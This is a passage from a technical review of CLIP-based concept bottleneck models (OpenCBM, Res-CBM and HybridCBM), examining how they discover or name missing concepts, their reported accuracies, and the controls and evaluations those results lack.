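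The evidence for the discovery step comes from a single species, the yellow-breasted chat. Tan and colleagues used the label-free bottleneck's phrases as the known concepts and searched two candidate lists. One came from LaBo, an earlier bottleneck with 50 phrases per species written by a language model. They built the other by asking a language model for the ten most important features of each species, which gave 2,000 phrases. The early picks included "tree" from the LaBo list and "melodious song" from the new one.

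They did not count how many picks were correct, ask people to judge them, or compare them with a concept deliberately left out of the known list. Their main text refers readers to an appendix for accuracy on CIFAR-100 and for the name-removal test on other datasets, but not for a test of discovered concepts. A shrinking remainder can't replace such a test, because a long enough list of random words would also shrink it.

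In a separate experiment, Tan and colleagues went from three LaBo phrases per species to five, and accuracy for the same bird, the chat, rose from 50% to 94.4%. They took the first five phrases in LaBo's order without using the search, so the gain is not evidence about discovery.

The phrases in that experiment also show that their literal meaning may matter little. The highest-scoring phrase for a photograph of the chat was "yellow-breasted chat has a yellow body with black streaks". It names the bird but describes it badly, since a chat has olive upper parts, a yellow throat and breast, and a white belly. Other phrases in the list described a black and white spider and a "widow", apparently because the language model confused the chuck-will's-widow, a bird, with the black widow.

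The search also runs separately for each species, so it produces 200 lists of phrases rather than a single list of missing concepts. Some concepts, such as a white eye ring, should help to distinguish several species. To find these shared concepts, a researcher could instead pick the phrase that most reduces the total squared length of the remainders across all species, as multi-signal versions of matching pursuit do.

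### What a name like "melodious song" can mean

The phrase describes a song, which a photograph can't record. It also describes the chat poorly, since the bird's song is an odd mixture of cackles, clucks, whistles and hoots. A phrase about the chat's large white eye ring would have been more useful, if the list contained one.

The most likely explanation is that writers mention song when they write about songbirds. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, so "melodious song" may point towards photographs of songbirds in general. Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, found direct evidence of such associations. They rewarded a language model for writing descriptions whose vectors were close to those of images of the class described. For CLIP and a set of flower photographs, 45% of the descriptions gave no information about the flower, and 64% of the rest described something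 other than its appearance. Using these descriptions still raised CLIP's accuracy to 73.7%, from 63.3% with generic templates. A non-visual phrase can therefore match images well enough to help classify them.

"Tree" might instead refer to something in the picture, since chats live in dense shrubbery and a classifier can learn to use the background. Tan and colleagues suggest checking whether accuracy changes when a word such as "sky" or "trees" is removed from the classifier's weights. A drop would mean that the word's direction matters, but that direction might encode birds that live among trees rather than the trees themselves.

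Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this difference for bird parts such as wings and beaks. For a species that normally has the part, CLIP's average score for it was 15.58 in photographs that showed the part and 15.61 in photographs that didn't. For a species in which the part was always absent, the average was 12.73. The score depended on the species, not on whether the part was visible. OpenCBM may strengthen this tendency, because its training pulls every photograph of a species towards the same prototype. Even a visual name such as "yellow belly" could then be little more than a label for the species.

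Tan and colleagues' third explanation for the odd picks is that the search turns to more varied phrases when the vectors for visual features are not accurate enough to complete the fit. A known flaw in CLIP makes this plausible. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) found that text and image vectors occupy separate cones in CLIP and three similar models. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a text vector as μ_text + V and the matching image vector as μ_img + V, where V is specific to the concept and each μ is the centre of its cone. Comparing raw text and image vectors therefore mixes the difference between the two centres with the concept.

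*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) corrects for this by subtracting the centres before it expresses an image as a sum of words. It also requires nonnegative coefficients, because a negative amount of a concept doesn't always mean anything. It removes words from the list so that no two have a cosine similarity above 0.9. OpenCBM's equations use the text vectors without centring them.

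OpenCBM's initial least-squares fit leaves R at right angles to every known phrase and therefore to their average, which is close to μ_text if the list is long and varied. The offset should then have little effect on the first pick. But that pick's vector contains μ_text, so subtracting the vector puts some of the offset back into R. The next pick may be a phrase that mainly cancels the offset, as c cancelled the excess of a. Refitting the known and new coefficients together after every pick would avoid this, so a non-visual phrase that disappears under refitting was probably an artifact of the method.

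Researchers disagree about whether to allow non-visual phrases in the list. *V2C-CBM* argues that they lower accuracy and interpretability, and builds its concepts from common words matched to unlabelled images. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues that concepts drawn only from visual content miss context and relations between things, which are often critical. For a missing concept, the choice depends on how the name will be used. "Tree" may accurately describe what a classifier uses, and be a useful warning that it relies on the background. "Melodious song" can't accurately describe what a classifier uses in a photograph, and a person couldn't correct its score by looking at the photograph.

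Removing non-visual phrases would not ensure a correct name either, since the search would still return the nearest visual phrase in the list. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) avoids a fixed list by classifying images from written captions and then extracting the caption phrases that most affect the prediction. Its concepts are still limited to what the captions mention, so a white eye ring that a caption leaves out can't appear among them.

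## Learning residual vectors and converting them into listed words one at a time

OpenCBM produces a separate list of phrases for each class. Shang and colleagues' Res-CBM instead learns a few extra directions that all the classes share. It then replaces them one at a time with directions close to words on a candidate list, and retrains the classifier at each step.

### The two word lists

Shang and colleagues took their candidate list from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which crowdworkers marked the objects, their attributes and the relationships between them. They kept the nouns and adjectives.

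The base list holds the concepts that the bottleneck starts with. It combines a general-purpose concept library with the words that ConceptNet links to the task's class names, and includes only words that are also on the candidate list. It has 237 words for CIFAR-10, 372 for CIFAR-100 and 177 for the CUB birds.

Shang and colleagues preferred single words because a phrase such as "small, black insect with six legs" fits few classes, while "small", "black", "insect" and "leg" can each help with many. They also wanted to avoid words like "amphibians", which can be harder to recognise than the classes themselves.

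### Training the unnamed vectors

The residual channel consists of D learned residual vectors, each with as many dimensions as CLIP's own. Stacked as the rows of a matrix U, they turn an image's feature vector f into D extra scores:

prediction = Ψc(W·f) + Ψr(U·f).

Ψc is the linear classifier on the named concepts, and Ψr is the linear classifier on the residual scores. In the post-hoc hybrid, the residual classifier receives all of f, which has 1,024 numbers in the CLIP model that Shang and colleagues used for most comparisons. In Res-CBM it receives only D numbers, where D is 10 on CIFAR-10, 15 on CIFAR-100 and 30 on the birds. A researcher therefore has a short list of directions to name, although on CIFAR-10, ten vectors for ten classes are enough to allow any linear correction.

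Each batch of images passes through the model twice:

1. The first pass predicts from the named concepts alone, and its errors update only Ψc.
2. The second pass adds the residual scores, holds Ψc fixed, and updates U and Ψr.

Each pass also penalises the complexity of the classifier it trains. Errors in the full prediction never affect the training of Ψc, so deleting the residual leaves a working concept-only model, as in the post-hoc hybrid.

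As in that hybrid, the residual can still repeat named concepts because the loss has no term that keeps the rows of U away from the rows of W. Shang and colleagues use cosines as scores and rescale each concept's scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to keep an unnamed vector with extreme values from dominating.

To find out how many vectors are enough, they added different numbers of them to the label-free bottleneck of Oikarinen and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose with each addition and levelled off at around 15 vectors.

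### Replacing a vector with a word

Once the residual vectors have been through this training, the conversion loop begins:

1. Delete one residual vector and its weights in Ψr.
2. Create a new vector, v_d, equal to the average embedding of the base words plus some random noise. Set its initial weight for each class to its cosine with the embedding of the class name.
3. In the first pass, predict from the named concepts and v_d together. Update Ψc, v_d and the weights of v_d to reduce the classification loss plus α times a similarity loss.
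4. In the second pass, hold all of those fixed, add the remaining residual vectors and update only them and their weights.
5. After training, add v_d to the named concepts and return to step 1, until no residual vector is left.

The similarity loss pulls v_d towards the candidate list:

L_sim = 1 − (average of the M largest cosines between v_d and the candidate words).

Shang and colleagues initialize v_d as the average of the base words' embeddings. Word embeddings cluster in one region of CLIP's space, and starting there speeds up training. They leave the candidate words out of the average so that v_d does not start too close to one of them and converge to it immediately.

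Using several neighbours serves the same purpose. When the number of neighbours, M, was small, the vector tended to get stuck on one word. When M was large, the vector kept switching between words, and both its accuracy and its similarity to the nearest word fell. M = 5 worked best. The weight α involves a similar compromise, and was set to 0.1. A low value left v_d far from every word, while a high value made it match words that did little for classification.

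Because the similarity loss averages over five neighbouring words, the vector that minimises it lies between those words and not on any of them. Suppose that every pair among the five has a cosine of 0.7. If v_d equals one of the words, its five cosines are 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, and the loss is 0.24. At the centre of the group, all five cosines are about 0.87, and the loss is 0.13. The classification loss can pull v_d towards one of the five, as Shang and colleagues intend, but the last part of that movement increases the similarity loss.

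In the published equations, v_d is a new concept that reduces the errors of the named concepts, rather than a translation of the deleted residual vector. The first pass trains v_d without the residual vectors, and this training does not start from the deleted vector. The second pass includes the residual vectors but holds v_d fixed. The same search could therefore run without the residual vectors, since only their number is used, to set how many words to look for.

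The new concept may still match something in the residual, since both respond to errors that the named concepts leave. Shang and colleagues did not report whether it does. One could check by correlating the scores of v_d with those of each original residual vector over a set of images. The loop also ends after D rounds however well the new words work, so an empty residual does not show that they captured what it held.

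### The learned vector or the word's own embedding

A finished Res-CBM appears to score images for "nectar" with v_d rather than with CLIP's embedding of the word, since the equations use v_d and neither the paper nor its supplement mentions replacing it. Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026) also read the method this way in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*. They group Res-CBM with methods that extend the concept list with learnable concepts, and object that such concepts lack semantic clarity.

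One ablation fits the other reading better. When Shang and colleagues lowered α, both accuracy and similarity fell, and they compared the result to choosing words at random. A less constrained vector should fit the classes at least as well as a more constrained one, so the drop makes more sense if they measured accuracy with the nearest word's embedding. Unstable training could also explain the drop, and the published record does not settle the question.

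The difference could be large. If v_d has a cosine of 0.8 with its word's embedding, then 36% of its squared length comes from a component orthogonal to that embedding. The classifier can use all of this component, so a vector labelled "red" could improve even a model that already has "red" on its list.

A cosine of 0.8 between v_d and a word's embedding does not necessarily indicate a good match. If every pair of words in a long list has a cosine of 0.7, the average of their embeddings has a cosine of about 0.84 with each word before any training. A researcher who reuses the method should replace each v_d with its word's embedding, refit the classifier and report the accuracy before and after the replacement.

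### Accuracy on everyday photographs

Shang and colleagues reported these results in 2024, all with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. LaBo appears here with 20 phrases per class.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Concepts | CIFAR-100 | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.8858 | – | 0.6995 | – |
| Post-hoc hybrid, with residual | 0.8757 | 175 | 0.6683 | 440 |
| Post-hoc, concepts only | 0.8044 | 175 | 0.5379 | 440 |
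| Label-free | 0.8677 | 143 | 0.6745 | 892 |
| LaBo | 0.8669 | 200 | 0.6736 | 2,000 |
| Res-CBM | 0.8803 | 237 + 10 | 0.6791 | 372 + 15 |

Res-CBM came within 0.6 points of the linear probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and within about two points on CIFAR-100, where it used far fewer concepts than the label-free model or LaBo. The table does not give the accuracy with only the 237 or 372 base words, so we can't tell from it how much the added concepts contributed.

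Res-CBM's lead over the post-hoc hybrid is also doubtful on CIFAR-100. The hybrid scored 0.691 in its original experiments and 0.699 when Liu, Zhang and Gu (2025) reran it in *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models*. The baseline in the table was probably poorly tuned.

### Before and after on labelled attributes

In a second experiment, Shang and colleagues tested the base list before and after discovery on the birds and on five parts of LAD, a dataset of photographs with attribute labels. They converted 30 vectors on each task and compared the results with a supervised CBM trained on the attribute labels. The last column below is the share of the initial gap to the linear probe that discovery closed.

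| Task | Base words | Before | After | Supervised CBM | Linear probe | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 229 | 0.7897 | 0.8979 | 0.8964 | 0.9432 | 70% |
| Electronics | 204 | 0.7709 | 0.8045 | 0.7826 | 0.8661 | 35% |
| Fruits | 197 | 0.4356 | 0.6624 | 0.5535 | 0.7393 | 75% |
| Hairstyles | 162 | 0.1429 | 0.3862 | 0.3388 | 0.4924 | 70% |
| Vehicles | 242 | 0.7548 | 0.8301 | 0.7907 | 0.8671 | 67% |
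| CUB birds | 177 | 0.5987 | 0.6243 | 0.6513 | 0.7214 | 21% |

The paper reports a mean of 0.5812 before discovery and 0.7009 after it, although the six "before" figures average 0.5821. After discovery, the model outperformed the supervised CBM on every task except the birds.

Some of the gain may come from extra training, because the concept classifier continues to learn in each of the 30 rounds. A comparison model trained for the same number of rounds without new vectors would separate the effect of extra training from that of the vectors. This comparison would be especially useful for hairstyles, where the base model scored only 0.1429.

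On the birds, 30 new concepts added less than three points. The model still scored below the supervised CBM (0.6243 against 0.6513), but that gap is weak evidence for or against the new concepts. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on the attributes that annotators had marked for each photograph, and the best reached only 37.5%. The species-level labels that most bottlenecks train on agree with those annotations about 82% of the time.

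A bird model that scores above 60% may therefore be identifying species from cues that its attributes do not describe. Saralajew and colleagues traced most of this extra information to features that cover large parts of the image. When they restricted a network to small patches, a classifier's accuracy at predicting species from the network's concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Res-CBM scores every concept from a single vector for the whole photograph, so its bird concepts have the same problem.

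On everyday objects, Res-CBM did better than the probe with one, two, four or eight labelled images per class. On specialised tasks such as birds and flowers, it did better with the fewest images, but the probe overtook it as the data grew. Shang and colleagues suggest that common words can't express small differences between similar classes.

### Later comparisons

Liu and colleagues developed HybridCBM, which also adds learned vectors to a list of known concepts. They compared it with Res-CBM by copying Res-CBM's published figures, rounded to 88.0% on CIFAR-10 and 67.9% on CIFAR-100. HybridCBM scored 88.03% and 68.38%. Res-CBM's unrounded CIFAR-10 figure was also 88.03%, so the two methods tied on that dataset.

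In 2026, Zhong and colleagues compared several bottlenecks using a larger version of CLIP, ViT-L/14. Their own method, CoAt-CBM, also learns which patches of an image to use for each concept.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | CUB birds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 97.93 | 87.26 | 85.48 |
| LaBo | 97.70 | 86.05 | 81.96 |
| Res-CBM | 97.83 | 85.20 | 82.12 |
| HybridCBM | 97.91 | 86.22 | 84.25 |
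| CoAt-CBM | 98.51 | 89.19 | 89.13 |

The larger encoder raises Res-CBM's accuracy on the bird dataset from 62% to 82%, a much bigger gain than its 30 discovered concepts gave. On CIFAR-100, LaBo now beats Res-CBM. CoAt-CBM outperforms even the linear probe, but it is not limited to the single image vector that the probe and Res-CBM use. In a separate comparison, *Caption Bottleneck Models* lists a still higher CIFAR-100 accuracy of 92.5% for the bottleneck from *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*.

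Zhong and colleagues also had the vision-language model GPT-4o judge whether each model's highest-scoring concepts were relevant to the image. They evaluated LaBo, HybridCBM and CoAt-CBM this way, but not Res-CBM, so the comparison doesn't measure the quality of Res-CBM's names.

### "Nectar" and "rough"

Shang and colleagues describe two pairs of classes that the base concepts could not separate in some photographs. The search added "nectar", which separated dragonflies from honeybees, and "rough", which separated peaches from hawthorn fruit. With these additions, the model correctly classified photographs that it had previously got wrong.

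A person can look for a "rough" surface in a photograph, but "nectar" is harder to interpret because nectar is rarely visible. Shang and colleagues explain the name by noting that honeybees often collect nectar from flowers, which suggests that the concept may detect flowers. If so, it should score highly for a dragonfly on a blossom and poorly for a honeybee on a wall. A person who relied on the name to correct the model would get both photographs wrong.

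Shang and colleagues give a similar example in their supplement. A television and a computer are both black and not furry, so those two concepts can't distinguish them, and they propose "Internet" as the missing concept. The word separates the two objects in everyday knowledge, but a photograph of a switched-off screen doesn't show whether it has a connection.

The paper includes no ratings of the discovered names and no count of how many make sense. Shang and colleagues also did not run the direct test of removing a known concept from the base list and checking whether the search finds it again.

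### Concept Utilization Efficiency

To reward short lists of simple words, Shang and colleagues introduced Concept Utilization Efficiency (CUE):

CUE = 10,000 × accuracy / (N × L),

where N is the number of concepts and L is the average number of letters in each. On CIFAR-10, Res-CBM has an accuracy of 0.8803 with 247 concepts that average seven letters, so its CUE is 8,803 / (247 × 7) = 5.09. LaBo with 20 phrases per class scores 1.61, because its phrases average 27 letters.

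The supplement uses the example of "green leaf" to justify counting letters. If the metric counted only concepts, this phrase would count as one and score better than the separate words "green" and "leaf". But N × L is the total number of letters in the list, so the phrase and the two words have the same total. Splitting a phrase reduces the total only when the list can reuse a part, for example when "green" also replaces part of "green wing".

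Dividing by length also lets a poor model score well on the metric. The post-hoc bottleneck with 175 ConceptNet words has a CUE of 5.11 on CIFAR-10, slightly better than Res-CBM's, though its accuracy is almost eight points lower. A model with "bird" as its only concept and accuracy at the chance rate of 10% would score 1,000 / 4 = 250. When Shang and colleagues count words instead of letters, Res-CBM scores slightly higher than the post-hoc bottleneck, 3.51 to 3.48, but the metric still has the same weakness.

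The formula does not work for concepts without names. *PCBEAR* (2025), which classifies human actions from body poses, uses 100 × accuracy / N because a pose has no letters to count. *VLG-CBM* (2024) proposes a different measure, the Number of Effective Concepts, which is the average number of concepts a model uses to predict a class. This better reflects how easy an explanation is to read, since a list of 387 words is manageable if each prediction depends on five of them.

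Shang and colleagues also estimated how many concepts a list should have. In theory, log₂ n yes-or-no concepts are enough to distinguish n classes, so seven could separate the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. This lower limit assumes that the right seven properties have names and that CLIP can score them perfectly. The upper limit is the length of CLIP's vectors, because with that many concepts even irrelevant words can match the probe. Res-CBM's 387 concepts lie between these limits.

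### No comparison with random words

The before-and-after results need another control to show that the search finds useful names. Adding concepts to a linear classifier's input, even irrelevant ones, never lowers the best fit it can achieve on the training images, because the classifier can ignore them. Shang and colleagues do not report a comparison with a classifier refit after adding the same number of random words from the candidate list.

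Other experiments show that random words can work well as concepts. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) made bird concepts from phrases of one to five random English words. With 512 phrases, accuracy matched that of attributes written by GPT-3, but with 64, the random phrases did much worse. Res-CBM's bird list has 207 entries, between those two sizes, so we can't tell from this result how much adding random words would have helped.

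*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* reports accuracy above 85% on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, when the concepts are either random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, describe how such a model may identify a cat partly through its scores for "doors" and "body paint".

Limiting the number of concepts per prediction makes the problem easier to detect. *VLG-CBM* found that accuracy with random concepts drops quickly as the Number of Effective Concepts falls. A fair test of Res-CBM would therefore compare discovered and random words at the same small number of concepts per class.

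If the finished model keeps the learned vectors, random words are too weak a control, because only v_d has been fitted to the task. A better test would run the whole conversion loop with an irrelevant candidate list, such as the Roman-law terms. If the resulting vectors classified images just as well, the accuracy would come from training v_d, and the names would add no support for the explanation.

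### Order, cost and the limits of the list

Each new word depends on the words found before it. If the first vector settles near "yellow", the next is trained to add whatever helps once "yellow" is available. If two later words make "yellow" redundant, retraining Ψc can reduce its weight, but the loop has no step that removes it from the list. Because each starting vector contains random noise, a second run could also produce different words. Shang and colleagues do not report how often repeated runs agree, which matters if a person treats the names as findings about the task.

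The sequence is also slow, because each round has to finish before the next can begin, and the bird dataset needs 30 rounds. Shang and colleagues acknowledge how much computing this takes and suggest searching for several concepts in parallel. That would require some way to keep two vectors from being converted into the same word. The current method makes such duplicates less likely by adding each concept to the model before looking for the next.

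The candidate list imposes a firmer limit because it contains single nouns and adjectives from everyday scenes. It may include "white", "eye" and "ring" but not "white eye ring". The final classifier adds the scores for separate words, and that sum does not specify which part of the bird is white. A bird with a white wing and a dark ring around its eye could receive the same total as one with a white eye ring. The preference for simple words is therefore a disadvantage on tasks where classes differ in how properties combine.

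Shang and colleagues say that how to choose candidates for such fine-grained tasks is an unsolved problem, and suggest that specialists' vocabulary could help. With a list of terms from a field guide, the search could find the eye ring, provided that CLIP's embedding of the term matches what birdwatchers mean by it. Any fixed list still excludes properties that its compilers did not think of, which is Liu and colleagues' main objection to Res-CBM.

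## Learning vectors and having a language model describe them

Liu and colleagues' HybridCBM also adds learned vectors to a set of named concepts. After training, a small language model writes a description of each vector, whereas Res-CBM pulls its vectors towards a list of candidate concepts. A description can be several words long, so a vector could be named "white eye ring" even if no list contains that phrase.

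### Two banks and a translator

Liu and colleagues use two sets of concepts, one fixed and one learned, which they call banks. For the fixed bank, they asked GPT-3.5 to describe what each class looks like, gathered 500 phrases per class, and kept a few, chosen either at random or with LaBo's selection method. The learned bank starts as random vectors, with the same number assigned to each class. The banks are equal in size by default, so a bird model with ten concepts per species has 1,000 fixed phrases and 1,000 learned vectors.

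A concept's score is the dot product of the image's CLIP vector and the concept's vector, with the latter scaled to length one. A sparse linear classifier predicts the class from all the scores. Training fits both banks at once, whereas the post-hoc hybrid and Res-CBM fit the named concepts first. The learned vectors can therefore capture information that the fixed phrases could have captured, so the model may not be usable without them.

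The language model, called the translator, has the architecture of GPT-2, but Liu and colleagues trained it from scratch to reverse CLIP's encoders. It receives the CLIP vector e of a text or picture and learns to reproduce the matching text by minimising

L = −(1/n) Σ log P(wordᵢ | earlier words, e).

For the vector of "yellow throat", the loss is low if the translator gives a high probability to "yellow" as the first word and to "throat" as the second. The translator's 1.7 million training texts are split about equally among captions of everyday photographs from MSCOCO, sentences from ConceptNet, and GPT-3.5's descriptions of classes.

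### Three losses that make the vectors describable

The translator was trained only on vectors from real texts and pictures. A vector trained purely to improve classification may resemble none of them, so HybridCBM adds three losses.

The discriminability loss makes each vector respond to images of its own class and not to others. For a vector c assigned to class k, and an image of that class with CLIP vector f, it is

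−cos(f, c) + γ·|0.85 − cos(t_k, c)|,

where t_k is CLIP's embedding of the class name and γ is a weight. The first term rewards a high score on the image, and for images of other classes its sign is reversed. Without this loss, a vector could be useful only in combination with others and have no recognisable meaning of its own.

The second term pulls the vector's cosine with the class name towards 0.85. Oikarinen and colleagues used 0.85 as a ceiling in their label-free bottleneck, discarding phrases too close to a class name. Liu and colleagues also describe 0.85 as a guard against excessive similarity, but the absolute value makes it a target, so the term also penalises a vector with a cosine of 0.5. As printed, the loss for other classes reverses this term too, which would push vectors away from the target. In the experiments, the pull towards the class names was stronger.

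The orthogonality loss penalises the absolute cosine similarity between learned vectors of the same class, and between learned vectors and fixed phrases. This should prevent several vectors from representing the same concept, and any vector from repeating a phrase already in the bank.

These two losses conflict. If five vectors of one class each have a cosine of 0.85 with the class name, their average cosine with one another must be at least (5 × 0.85² − 1)/4 ≈ 0.65, so they can't be close to orthogonal.

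The distribution alignment loss keeps the learned vectors in the region of CLIP's space that the fixed phrases occupy, which prevents them from drifting to places where the translator had no training examples. The loss uses the Sinkhorn divergence, which is based on how far the points in one cloud must move to match another and is zero when the two clouds coincide. Because the loss compares the banks as wholes, it does not pull any vector towards a particular phrase.

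### Similar accuracy, very different descriptions

Liu and colleagues tested the losses on the CUB birds by adding them one at a time. GPT-3.5 judged whether each description fitted its species, and GPT-4o judged whether it fitted a photograph. The researchers also measured the cosine between each species' average concept vector and the species' name. All figures below are percentages, as printed in the original.

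| Concepts | Losses | Cosine with class name | Fits the class | Fits the image | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, selected | – | 19.3 | 38.3 | 48.5 | – |
| Fixed, random | – | 19.2 | 30.9 | 47.3 | – |
| Learned | Classification only | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 84.60 |
| Learned | + discriminability | 71.9 | 30.0 | 34.8 | 84.36 |
| Learned | + orthogonality | 72.0 | 28.9 | 34.1 | 84.29 |
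| Learned | + alignment | 39.8 | 32.8 | 46.2 | 84.54 |

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its learned vectors can be named. The model trained with the classification loss alone was as accurate as any of the others, but almost none of its vectors had a description that fitted the image or the class. With all three added losses, GPT-4o accepted 46.2% of the descriptions, while accuracy changed by 0.06 percentage points, or three to four of the 5,794 test photographs.

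The near-zero entries probably have the wrong units. The paper gives the image result as 0.05 in a column of percentages and as 0.047 in the table of accuracies. The test used one photograph for each of 200 species and five concepts per photograph, for a total of 1,000 judgements. A single "yes" would give 0.1%, so one run could not produce 0.047%. As a fraction, 0.047 is 47 of the 1,000 judgements, or 4.7%. The 0.01 for class fit is probably 1% for the same reason.

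The number of dimensions in CLIP's space helps explain why accuracy survives without meaningful concepts. The version used here has 768 dimensions, and the bird model has 1,000 learned vectors. Even 1,000 random vectors would normally span the whole space, which is enough to match a linear probe. The vectors trained only to classify also looked random by the paper's measures, since their cosine with the class names was near zero, as was the average cosine between different species' vectors. The paper does not include a model with random, untrained vectors, which would show how much the training contributed.

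Once discriminability was in place, alignment raised image fit the most, from 34.1% to 46.2%. Orthogonality changed every measure by about one point or less, which may be because its weight was only a tenth of the discriminability loss's and because the two conflict.

The learned descriptions scored 46.2% on the image test, about as well as the selected fixed phrases, which scored 48.5%. With 1,000 judgements each, chance could easily account for the gap. The paper's text compares the learned descriptions with the random phrases, which scored 47.3%, although the model used the selected ones.

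But the test was lenient, because Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to answer "yes" if a concept had "any form of relationship" with the image. In their example, GPT-4o accepted "most abundant albatross species", which no photograph can show. The class test was also doubtful, since GPT-3.5 accepted only 38.3% of the selected phrases that it had written about these species. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the two banks' scores rather than relying on their absolute values.

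The class score of 0.46 that *Caption Bottleneck Models* appears to give HybridCBM is probably a copying error. It matches the 46.2% that Liu and colleagues reported for image fit, not the lower 32.8% they reported for class fit.

Zhong and colleagues' GPT-4o ratings are more independent evidence. They cover the top concepts for each image, whether fixed or learned. HybridCBM was more accurate than LaBo on all six datasets tested, but its top concepts were rated less relevant on all six. On the bird dataset, 35.56% of HybridCBM's top concepts were rated relevant, compared with 58.77% of LaBo's.

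Zhong and colleagues found an even larger separation between accuracy and concept relevance in their model. Without a loss that raises the scores of concepts belonging to an image's class, the model reached 98.43% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but only 9.88% of its top concepts were relevant. Adding the loss raised relevance to 89.64% and barely changed accuracy, which was 98.51%.

### What the learned vectors add to accuracy

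With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, HybridCBM scored 88.03% on CIFAR-10 and 68.38% on CIFAR-100, against 88.8% and 70.1% for the linear probe. Liu and colleagues also built a control called CaptionCBM, which replaced the learned vectors with the translator's captions of training images sampled from each class. It scored 81.8% and 60.7%, about six and eight points lower than HybridCBM.

The control shows that captions of sample images are a poor substitute for trained vectors. It doesn't show how much information is lost when the translator describes a trained vector, because the captions came from images. To measure that loss, a researcher would need to encode each vector's description with CLIP, replace the vector with the resulting embedding and refit the classifier.

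CaptionCBM's score is also surprisingly low, since LaBo, which uses only phrases written by a language model, scored 87.6% on CIFAR-10 in the same comparison. Adding caption scores to similar phrases should not make a linear classifier much worse, so part of the gap may come from how the control was trained or how many phrases it had.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept ten concepts per class and varied the share that was learned. The accuracies below are averages over ten datasets with the larger ViT-L/14 version of CLIP. The last row gives GPT-4o's relevance score on the birds.

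| Learned share | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, selected phrases (%) | 84.27 | 85.47 | 86.28 | 86.51 | 86.87 | 87.13 |
| Accuracy, random phrases (%) | 82.88 | 85.28 | 86.30 | 86.62 | 86.82 | 87.13 |
| Fits the image, birds (%) | – | 42.2 | 44.6 | 43.3 | 40.1 | 39.0 |

Accuracy kept rising with the share of learned vectors, and a model with no fixed phrases slightly outperformed the linear probe, which scored 87.09%. The relevance of the descriptions peaked at 46.2% when the two banks were equal in size, then fell. Liu and colleagues suggest that the translator works less well when there are few fixed phrases to align the vectors with. Choosing the share by accuracy alone would therefore lead to a model with no fixed phrases and worse descriptions.

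The accuracy gain also doesn't measure how many concepts were missing. On six of the ten datasets, ten phrases per class give more phrases than CLIP's space has dimensions. If those phrases span the space, the learned vectors add no information beyond the phrases' scores and only make that information easier for a sparse classifier to use.

Later work also reached good accuracy without unnamed vectors. In *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4o a few photographs of each class and asked it for concepts. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, their model scored 89.8% on CIFAR-10 and 72.1% on CIFAR-100 using only named concepts. However, the model learns to score concepts from labels that depend partly on the image's class, so its scores may contain more information about the class than the concept names suggest.

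### Concepts that restate the class

HybridCBM assigns each learned vector to one class, and the discriminability loss lowers the vector's score on images of all other classes. This makes it harder to learn concepts that several classes share, which are often the ones a search should find. For example, a vector that is assigned to one species and responds to a white eye ring will also score highly on other species with eye rings, and the loss will penalise those scores. Adding other features of the assigned species to the vector reduces the penalty, until the vector detects the species instead of the ring.

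The pull towards the class name has the same effect. Even with all the losses, the learned vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.40 with their class names, twice that of the fixed phrases. Liu and colleagues note that the classifier connects each learned vector mainly with its own class, more clearly than it does the fixed phrases. They interpret this as a sign that the concepts are discriminative, but a bank of class labels would show the same pattern perfectly.

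A language model can easily give a fitting description of a vector that represents a class. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) mapped the class weight vectors of three image classifiers into CLIP's space and used a language model to decode them into text. The text described the right class in more than 92% of cases. A description that fits the class is therefore weak evidence that a vector contains a new concept.

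Class names may also explain some of HybridCBM's success with few training images. With one image per class on CIFAR-10, it scored 90.80%, compared with 73.61% for the linear probe. A vector close to CLIP's embedding of "truck" can recognise trucks with hardly any training. The fixed phrases bring in similar knowledge, so the result doesn't show how much each bank contributed.

Zhao and colleagues tested the value of concepts tied to a single class by limiting how many each class could have. Accuracy rose sharply when the limit went from zero to one, and levelled off after two. Such concepts help prediction but come close to repeating the label. Separate concepts for each class also create duplicates, because a concept such as a tail or wings appears again for every class that has it. Zhao and colleagues merge concepts that score similarly across images and assign the merged concept to all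 the relevant classes.

HybridCBM could do something similar by training a smaller bank of vectors shared by all classes and removing the pull towards class names. Its descriptions would also be easier to assess without class names. *Caption Bottleneck Models* replaces class names and broader category terms in its captions with generic words such as "the object". If the same replacement left nothing but generic words in a HybridCBM description, its vector would not add a concept to the explanation.

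### Fluent descriptions of any vector

The translator produces text for every vector it receives, whether or not a suitable description exists. For example, it described every vector trained with the classification loss alone, but GPT-4o rejected about 95% or more of the descriptions it judged. HybridCBM does not report a confidence score that would help readers recognise these failures.

The wording of the descriptions may come from the translator's training texts as much as from the vector. The top learned concepts for a photograph of baklava included "a food is arranged on a large platter", which resembles an MSCOCO caption. Those for a clematis included "large, a seed plant", which resembles a ConceptNet entry. Those for a Laysan albatross included "lays 4-6 white eggs". A photograph of the bird can't show how many eggs it lays, and the description is false because albatrosses lay a single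 egg.

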